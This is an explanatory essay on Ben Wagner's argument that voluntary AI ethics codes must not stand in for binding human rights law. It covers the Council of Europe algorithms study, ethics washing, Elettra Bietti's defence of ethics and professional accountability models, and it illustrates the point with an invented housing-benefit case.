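# Ben Wagner's case for human rights law over AI ethics codes

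## Ethics codes, human rights law and Ben Wagner's work

Ben Wagner is a scholar of technology governance who studies human rights in digital technology. He argues that principles of artificial intelligence (AI) ethics must not replace human rights or regulation. He made this argument in a 2018 essay, the same year he served as rapporteur for a Council of Europe study of algorithms and human rights. He is also an editor of the *Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology*, first published in 2019. Other scholars have defended ethics, and some doubt that human rights law can achieve as much as Wagner expects of it.

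Company principles and arguments before human rights courts often use the same words, such as "privacy" and "fairness". But ethics codes and human rights law differ in who has to comply and in what a person can do when someone doesn't.

### From internet censorship to AI

Wagner studied internet censorship before he turned to AI. *Publications*, the list of his writings at his Austrian university, IT:U, includes a 2009 paper on deep packet inspection, which lets network operators read the contents of internet traffic as it passes. In 2012 he published a study of how internet infrastructure, institutions and international markets helped to create Tunisia's censorship regime. He received his doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence in 2013, with a thesis on freedom of expression and the regulation of online content, according to Inholland's *Onderzoek Ben Wagner*.

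He also worked on the trade in surveillance equipment. Wagner and Horth (2025), in *Digital technologies, human rights and global trade*, describe how European companies supplied surveillance systems to the governments of Iran, Syria, Egypt and Bahrain, and how the resulting public outrage pushed European states to control such exports. In 2012 and 2013, several of these states proposed additions to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The additions covered equipment for intercepting mobile phones, systems for monitoring internet traffic, and intrusion software, and they took effect in the European Union at the end of 2014.

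The Wassenaar Arrangement, which Wagner has studied in his own field, is not legally binding. Its members agree on a list, and each then voluntarily writes it into national law. Yet Wagner and Horth point out that all the members, and some non-members such as China, enforce most of the list. So Wagner does not treat every norm without legal force as worthless. He and Horth are more critical of governments that advertise an "ethical" foreign policy. They see a considerable gap between the claim and the practice, and they cite critics who dismiss the claim as "cheap talk".

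Wagner founded the Centre for the Internet and Human Rights at European University Viadrina in Germany in 2014 and directed it until 2016, according to his author page at Global Voices. Algorithms came up early in the centre's work, but only in passing. *Surveillance and censorship* (Wagner, Bronowicka and colleagues, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, deals mostly with censorship and surveillance by governments. It also says that the people who design algorithms to process information may interfere with free speech just as governments do, and that making such algorithms meet human rights standards would be one of many challenges in the coming years.

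Wagner then moved to the Vienna University of Economics and Business, where he was an assistant professor and directed the Privacy and Sustainable Computing Lab when the AI ethics debate was at its busiest. He is now associate professor of human rights and technology at TU Delft in the Netherlands, where he directs the AI Futures Lab. Since September 2021 he has also been professor of media, technology and society at Inholland, a Dutch university of applied sciences. In 2025 he also became professor of human rights and technology at IT:U, the Interdisciplinary Transformation University Austria. According to IT:U's *Ben Wagner*, his research group there studies whether industry effectively implements the rules regulators set.

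### The wave of AI ethics codes

An AI ethics code is a published list of principles for building or using AI. Companies, ministries and professional associations adopt these codes voluntarily, either alone or together. Lawyers call such codes soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct without being legally binding.

AI ethics codes came out in quick succession between 2016 and 2019. Wagner and seven co-authors took stock of them in June 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff et al., 2019). They compared the European Union, the Council of Europe, Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom, India, China, the United States and Australia, and added a chapter on international initiatives. They looked mainly at documents that the publishers themselves had presented as "AI governance" or "AI ethics".

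The codes came from many kinds of organisation. The OECD, whose members are mostly high-income countries, had just released its Principles on AI, and within weeks ministers of the G20 economies agreed on a set derived from them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation in the United States, had published 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar in 2017. In China, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued its own principles in May 2019, with support from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Microsoft and DeepMind also had their own principles. Google announced an AI ethics committee in 2019 and disbanded it soon after protests over one member's views. India was unusual among the large jurisdictions because its government had published no code.

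Despite that variety, transparency, explainability, accountability and some form of privacy kept recurring. The survey repeats Hagendorff's explanation that these principles are often the easiest to express mathematically. It found much less on the social setting in which AI operates, or on whether an organisation should use AI for a given task at all.

Almost none of the documents had the force of binding law. The exception was President Trump's executive order on AI of February 2019, and Daly and colleagues noted that even this was a series of directions to government agencies rather than a detailed set of binding ethical principles. They connected the lack of legal force with a worry about "ethics washing", the use of ethical talk to look responsible while avoiding binding duties. Their example was the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by a group of 52 experts.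 One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly called the process ethics washing after the final text dropped its "red lines", which were to be non-negotiable limits on the use of AI. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

The survey selected countries based on what its researchers already knew and left out Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Russia, so its "almost all" applies only to the documents it covered. Some existing law already applied to AI. The EU's data protection regulation, which includes provisions on automated decisions, had applied since 2018, and the survey criticised many codes for ignoring existing law on data protection, administration or fundamental rights. But there was no binding law written for AI in mid-2019. The European Union has since passed its AI Act and the Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty on AI, so the finding is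 now historical, though it describes the situation in which Wagner first made his argument.

### Human rights law and whom it binds

Human rights law consists of binding treaties that oblige states to respect and protect listed rights, and the case law on those treaties. Its global starting point is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The declaration is not a treaty, but two covenants turned its contents into treaty obligations, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights.

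Europe also has its own human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights protects mainly civil and political rights, such as privacy, free expression and a fair trial, in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The European Social Charter covers economic and social rights. The European Union has its own Charter and calls the rights listed in it "fundamental rights". These rights bind EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law.

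All of this law addresses states. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for officials, describes the Convention as setting binding standards for public authorities. But a state also has to protect people from one another and from companies. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a state is not automatically responsible for what a private firm does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the firm's abuses. In practice, the state does this through ordinary national law in areas such as discrimination, labour and privacy, and human rights apply to companies mostly through such law.

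The Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, also set standards for companies themselves. Every business should respect human rights, whatever its size and wherever it operates. It should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing the actual and potential effects of its activities on people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works, and telling the public about it. The Principles create no new obligations in international law, and they leave legal liability largely to national law.

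The best-known human rights standard for companies, the Guiding Principles, is itself soft law, so an AI firm's promise to follow it is about as enforceable as an ethics code. But a company that writes its own code picks its own principles, whereas the Guiding Principles cover all internationally recognised rights, and good works elsewhere do not make up for a failure to respect one of them. The Guiding Principles also cover states, which do have binding duties. Wagner and Horth call the Guiding Principles non-binding but add that many voluntary mechanisms have gained considerable normative strength in recent decades.

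Under the European Convention, individuals, groups, companies and non-governmental organisations can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but only after they have exhausted the remedies available at home. The Social Charter's complaints procedure is weaker. Individuals, such as a person who has lost a welfare payment, cannot use it. According to the Council of Europe guide, trade unions, employers' organisations and non-governmental organisations can lodge collective complaints with a committee of experts, but only against states that have accepted the procedure, which 16 of the Charter's 42 parties have done. The committee's decisions are authoritative interpretations that states must take into account, but they are not legally binding.

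### When a state may restrict a right

Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. But most of the rights that matter for AI, including privacy and free expression, can be restricted, and courts test each restriction in roughly the same way.

The restriction needs a basis in law, and the law has to be public and clear enough for people to foresee how it might affect them. It also has to serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the protection of other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. The strictest version of this last requirement obliges the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving the aim. The Strasbourg court does not always go that far. It asks whether the measure strikes a fair balance, counts the existence of milder options against the state, and allows national authorities some room for judgement, known as the margin of appreciation.

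The 2008 case *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* shows how the court applies the test. British police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people who had not been convicted, and the law allowed them to do so indefinitely. The court accepted that the database served a legitimate aim, the detection and prevention of crime, but found the policy disproportionate because it covered everyone the police had suspected, regardless of age or the gravity of the offence. The judges added that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance", a remark the Council of Europe now applies to AI.

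Judges can still disagree in hard cases about what is proportionate, just as engineers can disagree about what is fair. But the test puts the burden on the state, which must give its reasons in a fixed order to someone with the power to reject them.

### An invented case: a benefit cut by mistake

Suppose a public agency in a Council of Europe state uses an algorithm to detect housing benefit fraud. One of the algorithm's inputs is where a claimant was born. Ana, who was born abroad, meets every condition in the benefits statute, but the algorithm gives her a high risk score and the agency cuts her payment by 300 euros a month. Her neighbour, who was born in the country and has the same rent and income, still receives his full payment.

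The agency's AI ethics code includes the principle "be fair", which Ana can quote in a letter to the agency. A conscientious official might then investigate, restore the payment and remove the birthplace data. The code might have done more good a year earlier, had the developers taken it seriously when they chose the data. But the agency could also reply that the system is fair because it scores everybody by the same formula, or because it makes few mistakes overall. The code does not settle which meaning of "fair" applies. If Ana disagrees, she can complain again or go to a newspaper, but the code gives nobody outside the agency the power to order it to pay.

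Ana's position under human rights law starts with an ordinary appeal. Most European countries let a claimant challenge a benefits decision before a tribunal on the ground that it is wrong, and that would be her quickest way to get her money, with or without a human rights argument. The Convention adds a check on that procedure and gives her a further argument.

Ana can argue that the agency discriminated against her. The Convention forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the other rights it protects, so she first has to connect her case to one of those. The Convention protects possessions, and the Strasbourg court treats a welfare payment as a possession if the law entitles the person to it. She then has to show, by comparing her treatment with her neighbour's, that the agency treats people in the same situation differently because of their origin. If she does, the agency has to justify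 the difference with a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but using birthplace to cut the payments of people who have done nothing wrong would be very hard to defend as proportionate, since the agency could have checked Ana's papers first.

The right to an effective remedy is the check on the procedure. Anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated a Convention right must be able to take it to a national authority that can examine the substance and grant relief. If the tribunal refuses to examine how the risk score was calculated because the software company keeps the formula secret, Ana has a second complaint, about the tribunal itself. The agency cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the company, because, according to the United Nations principles, states keep their human rights obligations when they hand a public service to a private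 firm. Ana has no claim against the company under the Convention, only whatever claim national law gives her.

This right would help her even if birthplace had played no part. If the algorithm had confused her with another claimant, she could not argue discrimination. But the cut would still have no basis in law, since the statute entitles her to the money, and she could still insist on a tribunal able to correct it.

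Ana could also cite soft law. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers has issued a declaration on AI in social services that calls for human oversight to prevent errors in decisions of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopts declaration on AI-enabled social services*. A judge may find the declaration persuasive, but Ana cannot sue on the basis of it.

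If she loses in every national court open to her, she can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The outcome is uncertain, since the court had given only limited guidance on AI by January 2026. A judgment in her favour would bind the state and could award her compensation, but the national authorities would still have to reverse the agency's decision themselves.

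## Wagner's case that ethics should not stand in for rights

In the housing benefit example, human rights law gave Ana a claim that a tribunal had to examine, while the agency's ethics code gave her only a principle to quote. Wagner's argument depends on that difference. But he was also wary of regulation. In a 2016 draft report for the Council of Europe, he worried more about bad rules for algorithms than about ethics codes.

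### The Council of Europe study

In March 2016 the Council of Europe's committee of experts on internet intermediaries, such as platforms and search engines, appointed Wagner rapporteur for a study of algorithms. He wrote drafts, and the other twelve members, mostly academics and government officials, discussed them. The resulting study, *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), is therefore a joint work. TU Delft's catalogue lists it under Wagner, Schulz and colleagues and names all 13 members as authors. A note at the front makes the authors responsible for the opinions in it, so it is not official policy.

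The experts examined the right to a fair trial, privacy, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, the right to an effective remedy, the prohibition of discrimination, social rights and access to public services, and free elections. One example was software that scores defendants before a bail decision. If the score counts earlier re-arrests, and the police re-arrested some people because of their race, the software carries that discrimination into the new decision, where it is harder to notice. The experts also described officials who are formally responsible for a decision but only approve what the software has prepared, because they lack the time, context or skill to do more. These officials cannot give proper reasons, which makes it harder for the people affected to obtain a remedy.

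The study discusses ethics only briefly. The Council of Europe experts observed that the word "ethics" came up often in debates about algorithms, and they thought this might point to a "tactical move" by some actors to avoid strict regulation. They also offered another explanation, that people needed to think harder about how different kinds of norms work together. They gave no evidence for either explanation and named no company or government.

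The experts were firmer about who has to act. They said companies should respect human rights and may take voluntary measures, but they assigned states the task of devising effective mechanisms for algorithmic accountability. They reasoned that private actors should not govern algorithms alone, because algorithms can expand and redistribute power and resources in society.

Most of the nine conclusions concern public authorities. The experts wanted public bodies to be accountable for the decisions they make with algorithms, and people harmed by those decisions to have a way to get redress. They wanted every part of the public administration to do a human rights impact assessment, a structured check of whose rights a system may harm, before using an algorithm to make decisions. They also called for certification and auditing, specific standards for sectors such as insurance and banking, close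 monitoring of algorithms in elections, and more research and public education. They opposed any general duty on internet companies to automatically monitor what their users transmit.

For the time being, the experts favoured "regulatory restraint" over strict AI legislation, because regulators might not know enough to write good standards and because the rules themselves could endanger human rights. They preferred to begin with transparency and accountability, combined with general rules not tied to one technology. They still saw a role for ethics, and recommended both human rights by design and "ethical-by-design" methods, in which developers deal with ethical questions while they build a system. They also considered professional ethics or licences for data engineers, like those of doctors and lawyers.

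### From Wagner's drafts to the final text

Wagner's *Draft Report on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (2016) was more cautious about regulation than the final study. He rejected the view that nobody can regulate algorithms. Australia and New Zealand already required slot machine manufacturers to submit their software to regulators, under a standard so detailed that it prescribed a particular algorithm for verifying the software. But he wanted states to take "extreme care" in regulating code directly. He added that anyone who took his report as a reason to regulate the development of algorithms would be misreading it, because interfering with people's freedom to research, develop and test software would gravely infringe their human rights. On transparency, however, he went further than the committee later did. He wanted governments to make all their automated decision systems fully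 transparent, while the committee only encouraged institutions to explain how their algorithms reach decisions.

The committee discussed the draft later that month and wanted a clearer account of the rights at stake, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016). Wagner organized the second draft, *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (2017), by articles of the European Convention instead of by uses such as credit scoring and content filtering. He dropped his ten recommendations and added a section on ethical frameworks, where he presented professional ethics as an indirect way to influence algorithms and repeated his warning about regulating them directly. So in early 2017 Wagner himself was recommending ethics as something governments could try while they held back from regulating code.

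That draft's chapter on governance did not yet include the remark about a "tactical move". The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017) records that Wagner submitted another version in August 2017 and that the members agreed in September on further changes to the chapters on regulation and conclusions. They also decided to end with concrete proposals for states. The drafts do not show whether Wagner or a colleague wrote the remark, so it is safer to attribute it to the committee. The published study also dropped Wagner's warning against reading it as a call for regulation. Instead, the committee wrote that governments must be able to step in when industry standards fail.

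### Ethics as the new self-regulation

Wagner made the case in his own name later in 2018, in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, a five-page essay that he called a provocation (Wagner, 2018). He began with the confusion among policymakers, who agreed that something had to be done about technology but not on what. He argued that ethics gave them something to propose. Governments that could not or would not regulate could choose it as the easy option, and companies could use it to give meaning to the self-regulation they already had. In this world, he wrote, "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'". He exempted the many people who think long and hard about ethical frameworks from his criticism, which was aimed at the political use that others made of ethics.

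Wagner argued that a framework meant to go beyond the law can also give people an opportunity to ignore it. He connected this with a growing resistance to any regulation at all. The Internet Governance Forum, for instance, lets governments, companies and activists discuss rules for the internet but has no means of implementing them. Microsoft had proposed an international body for attributing cyberattacks in which states would play a minor part, and researchers at the RAND Corporation had proposed one without any states. These examples show organisations trying to limit the role of states, but none is about ethics, so they are weak evidence of whether ethics codes serve the same purpose.

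### Rights that nobody can claim

His main example was the European Commission's announcement that it planned to develop AI ethics guidelines based on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The guidelines would also build on a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the EU's main advisory body on ethics. Wagner asked why the Commission, if it wanted to start from the Charter, did not simply call for fundamental rights to be implemented in digital technologies. He thought the Group's principles added to the confusion. They covered human dignity, which is in the Charter, and sustainability, which he considered unrelated to fundamental rights, but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

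One possible answer to his question is that the Charter is addressed to public bodies, so a developer at a private company may need help working out what it means for a product. But the Commission could have given that help by explaining what existing law requires. Wagner objected to turning rights into ethical imperatives that companies were free to ignore.

Wagner called rights restated in ethics guidelines "potential fundamental rights". Privacy, for example, is a binding right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and people can rely on it in court against a public authority that applies EU law. If a guideline restates privacy as something developers ought to respect, nobody can sue over a breach of the guideline. The Charter right remains in force, and Wagner did not claim otherwise. He wrote that the restated version offered no "legal recourse of any kind".

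The Commission had threatened stricter regulation of AI. Political scientists speak of a "shadow of hierarchy" when people cooperate voluntarily because a government could otherwise force them to. But the Commission did not specify what would trigger legislation or what the law would look like, and Wagner thought it urgently needed to. He expected it to act only after frequent and widely publicised violations, so the guidelines would become binding only if people violated them often enough. He asked whether companies that believed in the rights in the guidelines should violate them frequently so that the Commission would make them real rights.

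Wagner was predicting how the Commission would behave, and he cited no earlier case in which it had waited for violations before acting. The EU has since passed its AI Act, so the threat was real. But Wagner also objected that, until such a law existed, a person harmed by an AI system could not base a claim on the guidelines.

Wagner's call for legislation in the essay went beyond anything in his drafts for the Council of Europe. The two positions are compatible, since in the drafts he mainly opposed rules on how people write and test code, and in the essay he wanted the Commission to say when and how it would legislate. Still, he had come to worry less about the dangers of regulation and more about those of delay.

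### Ethics washing and ethics shopping

Wagner borrowed both terms in his essay's subtitle, "ethics-washing" and "ethics-shopping". In a note, he credits ethics-washing to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. He took ethics-shopping from the European Group on Ethics, which blamed the danger on "regulatory patchworks" that let developers look for the place with the laxest rules. Wagner used the term more broadly, to include picking whichever ethical framework is most convenient.

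### Six criteria for a thick approach

Wagner wrote that law and ethics exist in parallel, that both can influence people for the better, and that they should meet in the design of technology. He thought that privacy by design, ethical design and human-rights-based design led to much the same practical advice. He still had to tell serious frameworks from empty ones, which he called "thick" and "thin", so he set six minimum criteria for a thick approach.

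The criteria apply to rights-based frameworks as well as ethical ones. A company that publishes a human rights policy but doesn't let outsiders check whether it complies has a thin approach, even if the policy cites many treaties. Wagner saw many similarities between the EU's data protection regulation and a thick approach.

Wagner said that the Commission's planned guidelines and the ethics work of the AI company Google DeepMind had failed to address many of the criteria, but he did not go through the criteria one by one. His evidence on DeepMind came from a conference panel, where a member of the company's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically it was acting. DeepMind was at the centre of a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which had been shared without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this.

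The data came from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found the trust had failed to comply with the law. The table below applies Wagner's criteria to the case and includes some facts he did not discuss.

| Wagner's criterion | The DeepMind case |
|---|---|
| Early and regular engagement with all relevant stakeholders | Not met for patients. The regulator found that the trust had not adequately informed them about the use of their records. |
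| A mechanism for independent outside oversight, which need not be public | Partly met. DeepMind appointed independent reviewers for its health work in 2016, but only after the data sharing had begun. |
| Transparent procedures that show the reasons for decisions | Not met at first. The public learned how much data the agreement covered from the magazine *New Scientist*. |
| A stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing some values over others | Unclear. Wagner does not report which standards the panellist had in mind when she called the company ethical. |
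| No substitution of ethics for fundamental rights or human rights | Not met by the panellist, who stressed the company's ethics while avoiding responsibility for a breach of data protection law. |
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict | Not met by the panellist. In her view the company was ethical, and the missing legal basis was the government's fault. |

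The last two judgements, which matter most to Wagner's argument, rest on his account of what one employee said on a panel. That account shows how a person can use ethics to deflect a legal question, but it is weak evidence about the company as a whole.

The six criteria also do not require a complaints procedure or a remedy, even though Wagner's main objection to potential fundamental rights was that nobody could claim them. A voluntary code could meet all six and still give Ana nothing to take to a tribunal. She would depend on the rule against substitution, which allows the agency to have a code as long as it does not replace the law that gives her a claim. Wagner therefore accepts ethics codes as an addition to human rights and regulation, but objects when companies or governments offer them as an alternative.

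### The *Research Handbook*

Wagner, Kettemann and Vieth (2019) edited the first edition of the *Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology*, which has 20 chapters on subjects such as surveillance, cybersecurity and internet access. The second edition came out in 2025, with 18 chapters and Susannah Montgomery as a fourth editor. The editors' claims below come from their introduction to that edition.

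Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introduction to the Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology* that human rights are interdependent, and that any one of them is meaningful only in a framework that protects them all. They therefore consider it a conceptual mistake to treat free speech and privacy as rivals, or to give up fair trials for the sake of security. They accept that states may restrict rights under certain conditions, but they distrust talk of "balancing", which they think often harms both rights. This supports Wagner's earlier complaint that the European Group on Ethics included some rights in its principles and left out others. The argument is less help to a judge deciding whether a newspaper may print someone's private letters, because the judge still has to weigh one right against the other, even if both belong to the same framework.

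The editors also believe that people can implement human rights in digital technology. They write that claims that this is impossible "lack a solid empirical basis", and that whether it happens depends on the willingness of those involved. Wagner made a similar argument in 2016, using slot machines to show that states can regulate algorithms. One working example refutes a claim of impossibility, but it does not show that the same thing would work for most technologies, or what it would cost.

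The 2025 introduction supports Wagner's claim that people can and should build human rights into technology. It never mentions ethics codes, so it doesn't support his other claim, that such codes must not replace those rights.

Wagner and Horth's chapter on surveillance technology exports, which is in both editions, gives an example of implementation. They present export controls as a powerful way to bring human rights into international trade, though not a cure for every problem. In the 2025 version, their examples of harmful exports include software from a German and an Italian company that was used to target Ethiopian activists and journalists.

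Security experts objected that the entry on intrusion software, one of the items European states had added to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, was so broad that it would also cover ordinary tools for protecting computers. The United States negotiated a narrower version in 2017. The chapter is good evidence that states can turn a human rights concern into enforceable rules for technology. But governments tightened the rules only after the harm had become a public scandal, which fits the pattern Wagner feared in his essay, although he and Horth do not make the comparison.

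*Relying on digital principles to complement existing rights* (Cocito and De Hert, 2025), a chapter that first appeared in the 2025 edition, comes closest to the problem of potential fundamental rights. It assesses the European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2022), which combines rights from the Charter with principles for the digital world. The declaration is explicitly "declaratory" and does not affect the content of legal rules or their application. Like potential fundamental rights, its principles therefore give nobody a new legal claim. But the EU institutions that signed it were open about how it relates to the law, as Wagner's criteria require, and did not present it as a replacement for existing rights.

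Cocito and De Hert question whether this mixture of rights and principles protects people well enough, and conclude that theories of human rights law may justify writing new digital rights into law. This goes further than Wagner, who in 2018 asked the Commission to implement the rights people already had.

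## The defence of ethics and Wagner's later work on professional codes

In his 2018 criticism, Wagner exempted people who think seriously about ethics. Other critics were less careful, according to the legal scholar Elettra Bietti. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she argued that the attack on corporate ethics had turned into an attack on ethics itself.

### Ethics boards and moral philosophy

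Bietti agreed that companies practise ethics washing, but she objected to what she called "ethics bashing", in which critics responded by treating ethics as nothing more than an ethics board or a self-regulation scheme. She argued that these critics mistake philosophy for a cover-up, set it against political organising, or dismiss it as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions.

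Bietti's examples in a longer version of her paper, for the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (Bietti, 2021), include two human rights experts. Philip Alston joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Paul Nemitz asked which AI challenges society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratically made rules. Bietti cited Wagner's essay only as a source for the term "ethics washing" and did not accuse him of ethics bashing.

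She used surveillance to show what moral philosophy can do that an ethics board usually doesn't. Many people feel uneasy about surveillance, but for different reasons. Someone who thinks it makes people censor themselves might still accept targeted job offers if these widen people's choices. If the main worry is that companies use the data to discriminate, rules against discriminatory uses might be enough. Someone who thinks covert watching is disrespectful in itself might want a ban. People who work out why they object will know better which law to ask for.

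Bietti was as critical of corporate ethics as Wagner, but on moral grounds. A company's ethics board can recommend correcting a facial recognition program that misidentifies Black people, but it usually can't ask whether the police should use the program at all. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and Bietti attributed this to political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not to the company's internal ethics process. She also thought a board could do some good and still mislead the public. Facebook's Oversight Board, for instance, rules on controversial posts while the company still designs its News Feed algorithm as it pleases.

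### What law needs from ethics

Bietti argued that Nemitz's question treats law as a set of facts separate from morality. She preferred the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that nobody can interpret or apply the law without taking a moral and political position. Human rights law supports this view well because its terms are so open. In the housing benefit example, the tribunal has to decide whether preventing fraud justifies treating Ana worse than her neighbour. The European Convention contains no formula for deciding this, so the judges need some view of what makes discrimination wrong.

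People also need moral reasoning where the law allows something it perhaps should not. In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech makes it hard for the government to regulate technology companies. Activists still persuaded IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to scale back facial recognition products that were legal to sell.

People also need a way to criticise the law itself. In the same special issue, Salomé Viljoen examined calls to embrace law instead of ethics and argued that law is as contested as ethics and helped to produce the crises in technology. A defender of human rights law could reply that courts already use it to correct bad national laws, as the Strasbourg court did with the British DNA database. But people who want a right that no treaty contains have to argue for it on moral grounds before any court can apply it.

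These arguments are convincing against anyone who thinks law can do without ethics, but less so against Nemitz, who was asking who should make and enforce the rules. One can agree with Dworkin about judges and still want a parliament, not a company, to decide how the police use facial recognition. Bietti herself concluded that morality requires effective laws and strong external checks, so her disagreement with critics like Nemitz is largely about what the word "ethics" means. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, saw the same ambiguity, with some people using the term for broad public debate about technology and others for narrower programmes run by industry.

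### Ethics as regulation's friend

Wagner accepted much of this defence in an article with Sylvie Delacroix, who worked on law and ethics at Birmingham Law School. The two contributed equally to the article, *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021). They cited Bietti and blamed the bad name of ethics largely on people who confuse it with a set of simple, ready-made answers. Delacroix and Wagner saw ethics as the question of how I or we should live, which people have to keep asking as they and their circumstances change. They called ethics the "critical best friend" of legal regulation, since law can remove pressures that narrow people's choices and ethics can question the limits that law imposes.

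They remained suspicious of companies and wrote that the real purpose of corporate ethics boards is to prevent regulation or reduce its scope, though they offered little evidence of what the companies intended. They were also wary of governments, which can use voluntary codes to go beyond what the law would normally let them do. Their example was the EU's code of conduct on terrorist content.

Delacroix and Wagner thought that some ethical debates distract from policy. The public was discussing whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an accident, when it could have asked why Uber was allowed to run poorly developed cars on public roads. They added that policymakers seemed more worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-like abilities, "will soon take over the world" than about machine learning in criminal justice. They cited a 2014 BBC report of a warning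 by Stephen Hawking, but did not show that attention to AGI had reduced attention to courts and prisons.

The article appeared online in January 2021, before ChatGPT, so the remark was part of an earlier debate. Wagner does not seem to have returned to the subject. None of the titles on IT:U's list of his publications up to 2025 mentions AGI or existential risk, though he may have discussed either in a paper on something else. The 2021 remark is poor evidence of his current views on AI.

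### From fundamental rights to "do no harm"

Wagner criticised the EU's ethics guidelines in 2018, before anyone had written them, and by 2021 he and Delacroix were able to examine the text. The expert group's draft of December 2018 called fundamental rights the "bedrock" of its ethical principles. It then set out five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, and operate transparently. Delacroix and Wagner argued that this stripped the rights of much of their legal meaning.

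The principle "do no harm" is hard to apply to free expression. A newspaper article that exposes a corrupt minister harms the minister. Under human rights law, a court would ask whether restricting the article was proportionate. A content filter developer guided only by "do no harm" might block it.

The final guidelines, published in April 2019, had four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Delacroix and Wagner were more cautious about this version, saying that it could lead to the same reduction and that programmers might find simple principles attractive because they are easier to build into software. They had no evidence of developers doing so. Their stronger complaint was that the guidelines did not properly define any institution or accountability mechanism, yet the expert group could still say it had taken fundamental rights into account.

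Taylor and Dencik's account of the group's work, which Bietti reported, supports the suspicion of ethics washing more directly. In their account, after months of discussion about "red lines" for AI, corporate members insisted that the document not use that phrase or the word "non-negotiable".

### A model from British medicine

Delacroix and Wagner found a better relationship between ethics and law in British healthcare, although it began with judges deferring heavily to doctors. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper. Suppose a surgeon's treatment injures a patient, and most surgeons have given up that treatment but a respectable minority still use it. The surgeon can win the case even if the judge thinks the treatment was too risky. The scholars Foster and Miola complained that the law had handed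 its responsibility for ethical questions to the medical profession.

That sounds like the self-regulation Wagner had attacked in 2018, although the Bolam test no longer decides what doctors must tell patients about risks. The profession has changed its own rules too. Until 1995 the General Medical Council's guidance dealt mainly with misbehaviour for which doctors could lose their registration, but the council then began to set out what good practice requires. Parliament also gave people from outside the profession a place on the tribunals that review whether a hospital may keep detaining a psychiatric patient.

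Delacroix and Wagner adopted the scholar Montgomery's view that the law should protect doctors' freedom so that they can act on professional values. They wanted doctors and the public to work out those values together, within limits set by law.

They acknowledged that data governance differs from medicine, and that only empirical studies could show whether technologists and the public would develop standards in this way. But they saw a similarity in the institutions, because medical bodies once mostly represented doctors and had little regulatory power, much like computing associations today. An association's code constrains programmers much less than doctors, because most programmers can work without belonging to any professional body, whereas a doctor who loses registration loses the right to practise.

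### Bodies that can expel their members

Delacroix and Wagner relied on the political scientist Mark Bovens's distinction between accountability as a virtue and accountability as a mechanism. Google's old slogan "don't be evil" depended on virtue. According to Google's chief executive at the time, evil was whatever the co-founder Sergey Brin said it was. Accountability as a mechanism is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

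In Ana's case, the engineer who included birthplace in the fraud system might have to explain that choice to a professional panel, which could find it discriminatory and expel the engineer. The prospect of a hearing might also make the next engineer more careful. But the panel could not order the agency to restore Ana's 300 euros a month, so she would still need the law for that.

Delacroix and Wagner found that two large international associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), lacked consequences for violating their codes. Under the ACM's code, members should treat violations as "inconsistent with membership in the ACM", but Delacroix and Wagner could not tell from the code or its enforcement procedures whether the association would expel anyone. They also thought both associations' standards were too vague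 for anyone to identify a breach clearly. They wrote that the state has to provide accountability if associations will not impose sanctions.

Professional duties might help in cases that courts find difficult, where a small decision by a subcontractor's subcontractor, or by the developer of a widely used software library, can later affect the rights of thousands of strangers. Delacroix and Wagner called people's exposure to such decisions "rights vulnerability" and gave failures in Sweden's automated unemployment benefits as an example. Such decisions may be hard to trace afterwards, which is a good reason to give the people making them duties at the time.

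### Quebec's Bill 29

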